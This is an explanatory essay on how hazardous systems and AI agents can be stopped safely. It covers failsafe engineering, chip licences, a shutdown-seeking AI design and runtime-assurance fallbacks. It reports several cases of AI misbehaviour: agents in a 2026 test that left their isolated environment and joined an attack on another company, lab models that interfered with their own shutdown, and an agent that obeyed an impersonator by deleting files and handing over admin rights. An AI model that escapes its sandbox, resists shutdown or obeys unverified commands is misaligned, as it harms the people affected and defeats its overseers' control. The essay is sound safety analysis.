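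A calculation based on random failures doesn't cover deliberate attacks. In 2017, hackers installed malicious software, now known as Triton, on the controllers that were supposed to shut down a Saudi petrochemical plant in an emergency. Nobody was hurt, and investigators discovered the attack after some of the controllers detected an error and stopped the plant.

The controllers failed safe on that occasion, but only because the attackers made a mistake. More careful attackers might have left the plant running with protection that appeared normal but no longer worked. Duplicate controllers would not have helped much, since someone who can change one can usually change the other. In the earlier formula, the common-cause share for such an attack is close to 100%.

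There is a strong argument for keeping at least one layer of protection that software can't alter. A relief valve held shut by a spring opens at its set pressure whatever the controllers do. Staff also need to control who can load new programs into safety equipment, and to check that the program running is the one they approved.

### Bainbridge's argument and the reply

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, is the classic account of why automation doesn't simply remove the need for skill. She observed that designers automate because they consider operators unreliable, but that designers make mistakes too. Designers also leave operators the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate, which usually include watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

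People are bad at watching a system in which almost nothing happens, and their attention fades within about half an hour. Taking over is even harder, because operators lose skills they rarely use and need time to work out what the process is doing. They also take over when something unusual has gone wrong, so they need more skill than someone who runs the process by hand every day. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automatic systems, which rarely need a person, may need the greatest investment in training.

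A stop that works by gravity or a spring doesn't require the operator to take over in the first minutes. It still depends on the skill of designers and maintenance staff, but they can work calmly. The operators at Three Mile Island cut the emergency water less than five minutes after the first alarm, whereas a technician testing a valve can take all day, follow a written procedure and ask a colleague to check the result.

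If a technician makes a dangerous mistake in one job in 100 and the colleague who independently checks the work misses one mistake in ten, only one job in 1,000 is left with a dangerous mistake. But if the colleague trusts the technician and just signs the form, this creates another common-cause failure, and the rate stays near one in 100.

The reply therefore depends on whether the work is calm and the checks are independent. Neither was true at Clapham. RAIB's *Serious irregularity at Cardiff East Junction* recalls that some railway staff at that time worked for weeks without a day off, which contributed to the accident. RAIB found signs of the same habits during a large resignalling project at Cardiff in 2016. An employer that relies on maintenance for safety has to give its staff enough time and rest, even when a line is due to reopen on Monday morning.

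Even with good maintenance, the reply covers only the stop itself and the time the safe state lasts. Specialists at the NEA's workshop thought that passive systems shift people's work towards monitoring, diagnosis, verification and recovery, which includes restarting the system. These tasks are close to the ones that worried Bainbridge.

### Why restarting usually takes more skill

A well-designed stop brings the system to the same safe state from many different conditions. A restart takes the system out of that state and brings the hazards back one at a time, in the right order. Many instruments and automatic controls work best in normal running, so they may mislead people at the low flows and temperatures of a start-up. Staff may also have to bypass some protection, such as a low-flow trip that would otherwise prevent the flow from starting. The fault that caused the stop may still be present.

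The explosion at BP's Texas City refinery on 23 March 2005 happened during a start-up. Operators were filling a tall distillation tower with flammable liquid and kept its outlet closed for hours. The liquid rose to about 48 m, when it should have been about 2 m deep. The level gauge covered only about the bottom 3 m, and it wrongly showed a level below 3 m and falling. A separate high-level alarm failed to sound. The liquid overflowed through the relief system and ignited, killing 15 people and injuring 180.

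In August 2008, a vessel exploded at the Bayer CropScience plant in Institute, West Virginia, killing two workers, while staff were restarting a pesticide unit after a long shutdown. An interlock was supposed to keep the chemical out of the vessel until the solvent inside was hot enough. The heater had never been powerful enough to heat the solvent easily, so operators were used to bypassing the interlock during start-up. This time, too much of the chemical built up, and the reaction ran away. The operators were also learning a new control system, which made an already difficult restart harder.

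Neither plant was in danger while it was shut down, so the staff could have waited. A factory owner can often delay a restart to bring in the right experts, repair the faulty instruments and rehearse the steps, although every hour of delay costs money.

An electricity grid can't wait so easily, because hospitals and water pumps have limited backup. Restoring a dead grid, known as a black start, means rebuilding it piece by piece, as operators did after the Iberian blackout, and reconnecting customers a block at a time. Supply must match demand throughout, and a small grid is much less forgiving than a large one. When operators connect a new block, the frequency begins to fall at a rate of

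R = ΔP × f / (2 × H × S)

where ΔP is the added demand, f is the normal frequency, S is the total capacity of the running generators and H is the number of seconds for which their spinning parts could supply that capacity from stored energy.

If operators connect a town that needs 50 MW to a restarted section with 500 MW of generators, where H is 4 seconds and f is 50 Hz, the frequency starts to fall by about 0.6 Hz per second. At that rate, it would take 1.6 seconds to reach 49 Hz, the point at which grids in continental Europe begin cutting customers off automatically. On a grid with 25,000 MW of similar generators, it would take 80 seconds, which gives the power stations ample time to raise their output.

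The town may also need more power than it did before the blackout, because its refrigerators and heaters all start together. If operators connect too small a block, the lightly loaded line pushes the voltage up. Operators have to match the voltage, frequency and timing of two restarted sections before closing the switch that joins them. Engineers can write most of this plan in advance, but the people carrying it out must adapt it to whatever equipment is damaged.

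Software can appear to have restarted fully when it has not. On the Cambrian line in Wales in October 2017, a signalling computer restarted automatically but failed to load the temporary speed limits. RAIB found that the operators' display gave incorrect information, so nobody saw that the limits were missing. Four trains ran without them, and one approached a level crossing much too fast for people there to get adequate warning. A restart procedure should therefore check that the system has recovered everything it needs, using a source other than the system's own display.

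Machine safety standards require a deliberate human decision before a restart. After an emergency stop, releasing the button must not restart the machine. In the humanoid robot cell that Ding and colleagues built, the stop stays in force until an operator clears the cause and confirms the reset.

Rules for stopping AI are much vaguer about this. Perez examined 40 legal and policy instruments and found that only seven contained binding requirements for stopping, and that none fully explained when operation may resume. In June 2026, the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, citing national security and a demonstrated way around their safeguards. The company could not separate its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. It restored access in stages over the following weeks, after training an additional filter that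 blocked the demonstrated method. The company had to understand the weakness to restore access safely, although it could withdraw the models without that knowledge.

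## Stopping the AI software itself

To stop safely, an AI agent needs a trigger, a force and a way of staying safe afterwards, as a reactor or a train does. The force is usually easy, because software stops when someone ends the program, closes its account or switches off the computer. The trigger is harder, because an agent can drift into causing harm through many small steps that each look sensible. Staying safe afterwards may be harder still, because the agent's work is often spread across computers that belong to several companies.

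An agent has two main parts: a model and the ordinary software around it, which Perez calls the program. The model produces text, which can only request an action, such as sending an email. The program holds the passwords and digital keys and carries out the request. Someone who wants to halt the agent can act on the model, the program, or the equipment that either needs.

### Six places to halt an agent

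Perez lists six such places, and a halt at any one of them leaves something running or unfinished.

| Place | Who usually controls it | What a halt there leaves |
|---|---|---|
| The model | The model's provider | The program may still carry out instructions that the model has already issued |
| The connections to tools | The company using the agent | The program may try again, switch to another tool or find another route |
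| The program's server | The company using the agent, or a cloud firm | The model stays available to everyone else, and someone can restart the program elsewhere |
| The model's servers | The model's provider | The program keeps running, with some requests to tools already under way |
| The chips | The chip maker or a regulator | Chips already sold keep working, because today's export controls only restrict who can get them |
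| The power supply | The electricity company or data centre | Effects on other computers remain, and the agent's logs may be damaged |

None of these halts reverses what the agent has already done. Messages stay sent, payments stay made and altered records stay altered.

Suppose an agent is paying 500 suppliers. The bank has accepted 300 payments, and the program has another 20 queued. If the company blocks only the model, the program still sends those 20. Cancelling the program's access to the bank stops them but doesn't reverse the 300 already accepted. Cutting the power also stops the 20, but it may destroy the record of which suppliers the agent has paid, and whoever restarts the job could pay some of them twice. A better order is to cancel the bank access, save the records, stop the program and then check the bank's own list of payments.

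The designer can make this easier by arranging the work so that a halt at any moment does little damage. An agent that moves a file should copy it, check the copy and only then delete the original. If it stops halfway, the worst result is a spare copy. Databases use the same idea to make a group of changes take effect together or not at all, but this is rarely available for changes that span separate services, such as an email provider and a bank. If the agent runs physical equipment, a safe halt also depends on whether people can work that equipment by hand.

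The six places do not cover everything. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents were in an internal test that was supposed to keep them apart. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages through a shared store of software components that they were only meant to read. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Perez counts the message channel as another place where someone could have intervened. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion into its systems without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

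### What stopped AI systems in 1,213 incidents

Perez also examined how often anyone stops an AI system that is causing harm. The data came from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue run by a non-profit, which contained 1,480 incidents in May 2026. Perez used 80 of them to develop the coding rules. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, then coded the other 1,400, each without seeing the other's answers.

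For each incident, the models recorded what had stopped the system, if anything, and whether a stop had been possible. If a stop was possible but nobody had provided for it, they also recorded whether technology or legal authority was missing. Perez excluded 187 incidents in which AI was only incidental to the harm, which left 1,213.

In 972 of these, or 80%, nothing stopped the system. The other 241 ended in the following ways:

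| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A company's decision, such as withdrawing a product | 76 |
| A government order | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A cut-off by a platform or cloud provider | 34 |
| An automatic technical cut-off | 32 |

Automatic cut-offs, the closest thing to a kill switch, made up only 13% of the stops. Most stops needed an institution to recognise the problem and decide to act, as when Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline in 2016 after it began posting racist messages.

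The 80% figure depends on a strict definition of a stop, which excludes withdrawals made after the harm was complete. In 2016, a security robot at a Californian shopping mall ran into a small child and then resumed its patrol. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but the incident still counts as having no stop.

In 632 incidents, a stop was possible but absent. Legal authority was missing in 506 of them and technology in 126. The pattern was reversed for agentic systems, where technology was missing in 30 of 35 such incidents. But those 30 involved 15 vehicles, eight robots, one other system and only six software agents, so the result applies much more to machines than to software agents that, for example, pay suppliers.

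The study's figures also imply that in most of the incidents where an agentic system was not stopped, somebody could have stopped it. Of the 1,213 incidents, 120 involved agentic systems, and about 38 of these ended in a stop. In 35 of the remaining 82, people lacked the technology or the authority to stop the system, which leaves 47 in which they had both.

Using language models to code the incidents allowed Perez to cover the whole database, but it also limits how reliable the details are. In 80% of incidents, the two models agreed on what had stopped the system, and in 60% they agreed on whether a stop had been feasible. Corrected for chance, their agreement was a modest 0.46 and 0.32, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

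The two language models can agree and still be wrong, because they probably learned from much of the same text and can make the same mistakes. Perez rechecked 24 incidents on which the models agreed, mostly hard ones, and changed the coding of five. Perez also personally settled the disagreements about agentic systems and physical harm, but judgements of how autonomous a system was remained among the least reliable.

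The database has its own bias because people seldom report a system that someone stopped in time, so the true share of harmful systems that nobody stops may be lower than 80%. The finding that automatic cut-offs are rare is more secure, since it would take many coding errors to reverse it.

### Chip licences that expire

Some researchers want AI chips to work like a dead-man pedal, stopping unless somebody keeps renewing the chips' permission to run. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) gives a detailed design. Petrie chose the dead-man principle because an "off" signal can't reliably be sent to a chip that is in an unknown place and not connected to the internet.

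The design puts thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, on each chip. Every block controls a simple but essential part of the chip's work, and operates as follows:

1. When the chip is switched on, the block's usage allowance is zero, so its part of the chip does nothing.
2. The block generates a random number, which the chip's owner would probably pass to an authoriser, such as a regulator.
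3. The authoriser uses a secret key to sign a licence that is valid only for that number.
4. The block checks the signature and increases its allowance.
5. Each operation uses up some of the allowance. When it reaches zero, the block stops its part of the chip until another licence arrives.

The random number prevents the owner from reusing an old licence. An attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use at most 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip.

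The loss of a signal causes the stop, as in a closed track circuit. But someone still has to recognise a reason to withhold the licence and decide to do so. If the authoriser's computer renews every licence automatically, the scheme has the same weakness as the pedal at Waterfall, which the weight of an unconscious driver's leg could hold down.

A refusal also takes time to take effect. If each licence covers a week of normal use, a chip can run for up to seven days after the authoriser decides to stop it. Because Petrie's allowance is measured in operations, not days, an owner could make the allowance last longer by running the chip slowly. These licences are therefore better suited to dealing with stolen chips or a broken international agreement than to stopping an agent that is doing damage now.

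**Who should renew the licences** is more a political question than a technical one. Petrie leaves it open but mentions national regulators and a group of countries as possibilities. Ansari (2026) reviews 20 such mechanisms in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* and expects many states to reject a system that lets someone else disable their computers remotely.

Sharing the decision would help, but the effect depends on the voting rule. Suppose five governments sign licences, and each has an independent 1% chance of missing a renewal by accident. If all five must sign, about 4.9% of renewals will fail by mistake. If any three signatures are enough, about 0.001% will. But three governments would then have to refuse before the chips stopped, so one or two that saw a real danger could not stop them.

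If a licence lapsed by mistake, a hospital's software could stop along with a dangerous agent, because the chip does not distinguish between them. If the authoriser lost all its keys, the chips would never work again, so Petrie proposes keeping backup keys in several places. He also suggests licences that last for days in case the network fails, with satellite links or hand-carried storage devices as a fallback.

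Power cuts would be another problem. The allowance returns to zero whenever the chip restarts, so after a blackout every chip would need a new licence, even if its old one had days left. A region recovering from a blackout like the one in Spain and Portugal would need working communications before its AI chips could work again.

Letting chips keep some function when their licence lapses would reduce the damage. Ansari describes a proposal from the research organisation RAND in which an unlicensed chip falls back to 1% of its normal performance. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests always allowing a basic set of safe actions. Either would keep some useful services going, but 100,000 chips at 1% still have the computing power of 1,000 chips at normal performance, which could be enough to run many copies of a model.

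**No working chip off-switch exists yet.** Ansari rates the idea as technically plausible but still in need of research. He cites an estimate that on-chip controls would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become widespread. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that data-centre chips already in use would stay outside the scheme during that transition.

Current chips might be able to enforce licences through an update to their firmware, the basic software built into a device. This would be quicker, but according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), it is very unlikely to withstand a government that wanted to break it. Security cameras around the chips might at least reveal tampering.

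The US Congress has concentrated on finding chips rather than switching them off. The Chip Security Act would require exported chips to have a way to show whether anyone has diverted them illegally, according to the text quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026). *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Congress was considering three chip measures for its annual defence bill in November 2026.

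The semiconductor industry's association has called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But one of the Act's sponsors says Nvidia representatives privately told him the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Tracking could give an authoriser a reason to withhold a licence, but it would not stop the chip from running.

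### A system whose main goal is to shut down

Under licences, people decide whether to stop an AI. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) explores how an AI reaching a dangerous level of ability could trigger the stop without a human decision.

The usual worry is that almost any goal gives a capable system a reason to avoid being switched off, since it cannot finish the task afterwards. Conitzer instead makes shutdown the system's main goal and useful work its second. A system too weak to reach its own off switch would do the work, while one that became dangerously capable could reach the switch and would use it.

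The system would run inside two sandboxes, or closed-off computing environments, one within the other. The designers would make the outer sandbox as strong as they can, and the inner one weak enough that a system with any worrying ability could escape it. The shutdown button would be just outside the inner sandbox.

For example, the designers could set up a public website that shuts the system down if anything visits it. A system whose main goal is to be shut down could then achieve that goal as soon as it found a way to browse the internet freely. To guard against manipulation, the designers could add puzzles about what people are thinking. These should be easier than manipulating a real person, so that the system solves them before it becomes dangerous.

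This resembles the temperature feedback in the EBR-II reactor, where rising temperature itself reduced the power. If it worked, nobody on duty would need to recognise the danger, decide to stop or press anything. But the reactor's feedback follows from physics, whereas developers have to train a goal into an AI system, and the training may not produce the goal they intended.

Conitzer sets out four assumptions under which developers would never create a dangerous system of this kind:

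- For every dangerous set of abilities, there is a lower set that is already enough to escape the inner sandbox.
- Developers will test a system that falls between the two before they try a more powerful one.
- That system will immediately escape and press the button.
- The developers will then stop building stronger systems.

Suppose a test scores persuasion from 0 to 100, a system becomes dangerous at 70, and the inner sandbox opens at 50. If successive systems score 45, 60 and 75, the second shuts itself down and the developers never build the third. If they go straight from 45 to 75, the developers get no warning. The safeguard therefore depends on a system scoring between 50 and 70 before any system scores higher, and the same must be true of every other dangerous ability, including those nobody has thought to measure.

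Conitzer raises several objections to his own proposal:

- **The system might not shut down promptly.** If its training also taught it to complete every task, it might finish the work first and make major changes in the world along the way.
- **It might do harm in order to shut down.** It could create other AI systems to make sure that it stayed off, for example.
- **People might come to depend on it.** A system could work for years and then find a way to shut itself down when society could no longer manage without it.
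- **It might waste effort.** A system that spent its time looking for the exit would be less useful, so companies might not adopt the idea.
- **Developers might undo the protection.** Each time the system shut itself down, they could strengthen the inner sandbox and try again.

The last objection is probably the most serious, because no improvement to the software can answer it. A company whose valuable system keeps shutting down may be tempted to bypass the protection, much like staff at a plant with frequent spurious trips. Conitzer presents the idea as one tool among several and warns that it should not make anyone confident enough to speed up AI development. That seems right, since the approach could catch some dangers that other methods miss but is too uncertain to rely on alone.

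### When the system might act against the stop

Passive devices in reactors, trains and chemical plants mainly protect against faults, whereas a capable AI system might look for ways to avoid being stopped. This is the main reason to be careful about applying lessons from engineering to AI. Calculations that assume random failures do not cover such a system, just as they did not cover the attack on the Saudi plant's safety controllers.

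In laboratory experiments, AI models have sometimes interfered with their own shutdown, but these experiments do not show how common this is in ordinary use. Perez found only two incidents in the database that resembled resistance. In 2022, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco drove away from a police officer who had stopped it. In 2025, the chatbot Grok kept inserting a political topic into unrelated answers despite its operators' first attempts to correct it. Neither incident is good evidence that a system was trying to stay switched on, and the car may have been moving to a better place to stop.

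Cutting the power or cancelling credentials needs no cooperation from the model, which is a good reply to the worry that it might resist being shut down. As Perez explains, a model's output does nothing until a program carries it out, and that program is conventional software. Once a bank has cancelled a model's password, the model's arguments against being shut down have no effect on the bank.

This reply is convincing for an agent that has stayed within its original limits, but weaker for one that has obtained passwords its operators don't know about or copied itself to a computer they don't control. The OpenAI agents in July 2026 had got out of their test environment and into another company's systems, so cancelling only the permissions OpenAI had given them might not have stopped them.

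Someone also has to decide to cut the power in time. A capable system might hide the evidence that would justify a shutdown, and the people in charge may hesitate if thousands of customers depend on the system.

A designer can make an agent easier to stop by giving it few permissions and placing the stop where the agent cannot change it. For example, the agent's credentials could expire after 15 minutes unless a separate system renewed them, so the agent would lose its access if the renewals stopped. This applies the dead-man principle with ordinary software, so companies can use it now, without waiting years for new chips. It works only if the agent cannot access the renewal system.

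Agents can also stop too readily. Perez describes a case in which a stranger changed his display name to match that of an agent's owner and told the agent to shut down. It did so, and also deleted its files and gave the stranger its administrative privileges. A stop command therefore needs some check on who is giving it.

That check makes the stop harder to use, whereas anyone can press an escalator's stop button. A sensible compromise is to let many people pause an agent or raise an alarm, but require proof of identity before it deletes files, hands over control or starts again. A false pause would usually do little harm if the agent's work can safely wait.

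### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system, normally the company that develops it and puts it on the market, to build in a stop button or something similar. The company that uses the system assigns people to oversee it, and they may press the button, but no public authority has the power to press it.

The Act does not define "safe state", so it is unclear whether a button would be acceptable if it blocked only the model and let the supplier agent's 20 waiting payments go out. To make a meaningful claim, a provider should state which of the six places the button acts on, what continues afterwards and how long the system can safely stay in that condition.

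The Act also requires a company using a high-risk system to suspend it if the company has reason to think the system presents a risk. The company must then inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. Providers must report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 10 if someone has died. Perez points out that nobody has to confirm that the system has stopped running.

The duty to build the stop can also fall on a company that doesn't control the model. A business that puts its own name on a high-risk system, or changes it substantially, becomes the provider and takes on that duty. But the original developer may still be running the model on its own servers, where the new provider cannot access it.

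Of the 40 legal and policy instruments in Perez's survey, only three have binding rules for halting a system in operation: the EU's Act, a Korean law and a Vietnamese one. In Korea, the head of any central government agency can require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people, and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. But the law doesn't make any of these officials responsible for being ready to use that power.

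No US law specifically about AI gives the government a similar power. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representative Ted Lieu introduced in July 2026, would create one over large developers. These companies would have to be able to stop a model from producing output, end access to it, suspend a particular pattern of use and shut the system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order these measures after certain kinds of incident.

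As of early October 2026, the bill had one cosponsor, had gone to a House subcommittee and had not become law. It would require companies to preserve the model and its operating records during a stop, which would help investigators. But it does not cover the chips or the power supply, or specify the order in which to use the four measures. That order can determine whether an agent with work in progress stops safely.

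Stopping an AI system can also harm people who rely on it. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. Perez found only one other proposal that considered the harm a shutdown itself could cause.

### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

In June 2026, a US government order led Anthropic to withdraw two AI models from all users. The company had released one of them, Claude Fable 5, to the public on 9 June, with filters that sent requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. The other, Claude Mythos 5, was a version with some safeguards lifted, available only to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure companies.

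The Commerce Department issued the order on 12 June under export-control powers. It barred all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees, from both models. Perez cites an Axios report that the company had 90 minutes to comply.

The force worked because Anthropic controlled access to the models and was willing to cut it. The trigger was disputed. The government pointed to a method of getting round the filters but did not publish a specific national-security finding. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, that other public models had similar abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. A stop button could not have settled this dispute, so someone with technical knowledge had to judge who was right.

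The stop also went further than the order required, because the company could not bar only foreign nationals. A designer who expects orders of this kind should build and test finer controls in advance. Full public access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

This case was relatively easy because the company obeyed, the models did not resist, and Anthropic controlled the access points to the service. If Anthropic had published the models for anyone to download, it could still have closed its own service within the same 90 minutes, but copies on other people's computers would have kept running.

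## Designing an AI-run service that can be stopped without skill

One switch may be enough to disconnect an AI system from a town's water supply. But if only the AI can run the pumps, stopping it cuts off the town's water, so the person at the switch has good reason to hesitate. When ordinary controls take over as soon as the AI loses its connection, a caretaker can throw the switch, and the worst result of a mistake is probably a higher electricity bill.

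The designer's main task is therefore to give the service a simple fallback, like those that aircraft and robots already have.

### A simple controller behind a complex one

In 2001 the computer scientist Lui Sha published *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, which Crenshaw (2008) summarises as a way to keep the safety of one program while gaining the features of another. In this arrangement, called Simplex, a complex controller runs the system until it is about to cause danger, and then a simple controller takes over. Engineers have verified the simple controller, but verifying the complex one is impossible or would cost too much.

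Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, illustrates the idea with sorting a list. Suppose one sorting program is fast but too complicated to verify, and another is slow but provably correct. The system lets the fast program rearrange the items but not add, delete or change any. It then checks that the result is in order, which takes little time. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead. The final list is always correct, whatever the fast program does. Sha points out that a person could take the fast program's place.

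Controlling a machine is harder because there is often no way to tell whether a command is correct. Sha's solution is to check whether a command would leave the machine stable enough for the simple controller to manage. The system rejects the command if it might not, and otherwise accepts it, even if it is foolish. Simplex therefore limits the harm an AI can do but doesn't ensure that the AI runs the service well.

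The Boeing 777 uses a similar arrangement. Its normal flight controls are complex and perform well in a wide range of conditions. Its secondary controls come from the Boeing 747 and had been in use for more than 25 years when Sha was writing. The normal controls should keep the aircraft within the conditions that the secondary controls can handle.

### When the backup has to take over

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) distinguishes admissible states, which satisfy every safety limit, from recoverable states, which are admissible states from which the simple controller can keep the system within those limits from then on. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) shows why a monitor that checks only for collisions would act too late, using the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles an hour.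 The car has not hit anything yet, but no brakes could stop it in time.

The car's braking distance sets the boundary of the recoverable region:

d = v² / (2a)

where d is the distance needed to stop, v is the speed and a is the braking rate. At 20 m/s, with brakes that slow the car by 5 m/s every second, d is 40 m. The backup has to take over earlier than that, because the monitor checks the car only at intervals. If it checks ten times a second, the car can travel 2 m before the next check. If the AI is also accelerating by 3 m/s every second, the extra speed adds another 1.2 m to the braking distance. The monitor should therefore hand over at about 43 m.

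This calculation depends on a good estimate of what the backup can do. If the designer overestimates the recoverable region, the backup takes over too late, while underestimating it makes the backup keep interrupting an AI that was doing no harm. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, reduced these needless interruptions for a small wheeled robot by working out separate regions for different driving conditions in advance. They also let the monitor choose between several backup controllers. This kept the robot safe when the team introduced faults and when a controller trained by imitation was driving. Each decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst, less than a tenth of the time between commands.

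### An unconscious pilot

Simplex is a form of runtime assurance, in which a monitor watches a controller during operation and overrides its unsafe commands. The controller can be a person. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out while turning an F-16 over Arizona at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds, while the instructor, in another aircraft, shouted over the radio for the student to recover. An automatic system then rolled the wings level and pulled the nose up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

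The instructor had recognised the danger and knew what to do but couldn't reach the controls. For this one hazard, the automatic system took over detecting the danger, choosing a response and carrying it out. It did not land the aircraft, so the pilot still had to wake up to do that.

The designers of the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System gave "do no harm" and "do not interfere" priority over preventing collisions. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order was critical to getting pilots to accept the system. One pilot said during development that a single needless pull-up would probably make pilots switch it off. The designers measured when pilots felt they had to pull up, and set the system to act only when less than 1.5 seconds remained to avoid a collision. A backup for an AI-run service also needs to avoid activating needlessly, because staff bypass equipment that keeps tripping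 for no reason.

The F-16 system returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is clear of the ground. This makes sense for a pilot who may have recovered, but it is a poor rule for an AI that has just pushed a service to its limits, because the AI may well do so again. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) says that in traditional Simplex, the simple controller keeps control permanently after the switch. That is a better default for a service that unskilled people may have to stop. The AI should be reconnected only when someone who knows why it lost control deliberately decides to do so.

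Runtime assurance also suits AI because developers change AI models often, and engineers don't have to verify the monitor and backup again each time the complex controller changes. Hobbs and colleagues warn, however, that runtime assurance should add to people's confidence in the main controller rather than replace it.

### Why the backup must not need the AI

Sha lists three properties that engineers have to verify. Faults in the complex part must not be able to corrupt the simple part, the simple part must run on time, and it must work correctly despite every fault the designers allowed for. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the guarantee holds only if both the monitor and the backup controller run correctly.

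The first property is the one an AI-run service is most likely to lose, often through small conveniences. An engineer may have the backup read the tank level from the AI's database because the figures there are cleaner. The backup may run on the same server, use the same network or need a password that the AI's software manages. In each case, a fault in the shared part, or an attacker who got into it, could disable both controllers. *S3A* (Mohan, Bak and colleagues, 2012) proposed a more secure version of Simplex after the Stuxnet worm showed that outsiders could attack industrial control systems, including those that run power and water plants.

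Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, prove that checks during operation can replace advance verification of the backup, so the backup does not have to be simple. In one of their case studies, neural networks prevented collisions between F-16s even though the networks sometimes gave unsafe commands. The result is useful where no simple controller is good enough. But the checks still have to run correctly and on time, and Jäger and colleagues warn that checks of this kind may miss their deadlines on small computers. A float and a switch are easier for a water company to understand, test and repair.

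### A town water supply

In this invented example, a town of 50,000 people uses 10,000 cubic metres of water a day, or 200 litres each. Pumps lift clean water from a treatment works to a 5,000-cubic-metre tank on a hill, and gravity carries it down to the taps. An AI decides when to run the pumps, how much chlorine to add and whether a pipe may be leaking.

If the pumps stop, a full tank lasts 12 hours. If everyone cuts their use to 50 litres a day, the town needs only 2,500 cubic metres a day and the tank lasts 48 hours. How long the tank lasts is the town's grace period, and like a reactor's, it depends on the conditions at the start. An AI that minimises electricity costs may let the tank run low while it waits for the cheap night rate. If the tank is only a fifth full when the AI fails, the water lasts 2.4 hours at normal use.

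Float switches prevent this. Suppose the water company wants to keep at least 2,500 cubic metres in the tank. Its pumps can deliver 600 cubic metres an hour, and the worst morning peak is 800 an hour for three hours, so the tank would lose 600 cubic metres during that peak even with the pumps at full power. The backup therefore has to take over when the tank drops to 3,100 cubic metres. This is the same rule as for the car and the wall, but the company can apply it without a computer by setting a float at that level.

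The tank's float should connect directly to the pump starters so that it overrides the AI. While the water is high enough, the float holds a circuit closed and the AI may control the pumps. If the water drops or the wire breaks, the circuit opens and the pumps run. A second float near the top turns them off. If the second float fails, the tank overflows through a pipe to a drain, which wastes water but leaves the town supplied.

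**The chlorine equipment should fail closed**, adding nothing if it loses power or its signal, because too much chlorine could poison people. But the pumps would then fill the tank with undisinfected water, so the same fault also has to stop the pumps, even when the low float signals that the tank needs water. The town then uses the treated water already in the tank.

If only the AI has failed, chlorination doesn't need to stop. A simple controller can add a fixed amount of chlorine for each cubic metre pumped. At 1 gram per cubic metre, the town uses 10 kg a day, and the equipment should draw on a container that holds no more than that. If all 10 kg went into the tank when it held only 2,500 cubic metres, and mixed evenly, it would add 4 grams per cubic metre. Together with the normal dose of 1 gram, the total would be 5 grams per cubic metre, which is the World Health Organization's guideline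 limit. The size of the container therefore limits a gradual overdose, whatever the AI or an attacker does. Uneven mixing could still leave too much chlorine in some of the water.

The manual stop is a large marked button at the treatment works. It breaks the circuit that carries the AI's commands, so the floats control the pumps and chlorine is added at a fixed dose. Anyone can press it without a password. The only effect of pressing it by mistake is that the pumps run at more expensive times.

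A second button should stop the water coming in, for example if someone smells diesel at the river intake. Its label should explain how it differs from the first button, because pressing it starts the 12-hour clock. It is still reasonable to let anyone use it, since staff have hours to correct a false alarm.

### What the town still needs skilled people for

If the AI is disconnected but everything else works, the town can run for about a day before anyone has to refill the chlorine container. Other faults leave less time.

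| Task | Time available |
|---|---|
| Find and close off a burst main that is losing 700 cubic metres an hour | About 4.5 hours from a full tank |
| Restore the pumps or the chlorine, or bring in water from elsewhere | 12 hours from a full tank, or 6 from the minimum level |
| The same, if everyone uses only 50 litres a day | 48 hours from a full tank, or 24 from the minimum level |
| Refill the chlorine container and test the water by hand | 1 day |
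| Find out why the AI failed and reconnect it | No fixed limit |

The burst main is the most urgent problem because the AI was also the leak detector. The company should install a simple alarm for unusually high flow out of the tank. A valve that closed automatically would be riskier because it might shut off the water when the high flow came from a fire crew's hoses.

The 48-hour figure assumes that people cut back immediately. In practice, somebody has to decide to ask them, and the message has to reach 50,000 people. If that takes six hours, the town will have used 2,500 cubic metres, and the rest will last another 24 hours, for a total of 30. Each hour of delay at normal use uses as much water as four hours at the lower rate, so the company should write the message and arrange how to send it before anything goes wrong.

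Gravity also has limits. If a tall building pumps water to its upper floors, those floors will lose water in a power cut, however full the tank is.

### An electricity grid

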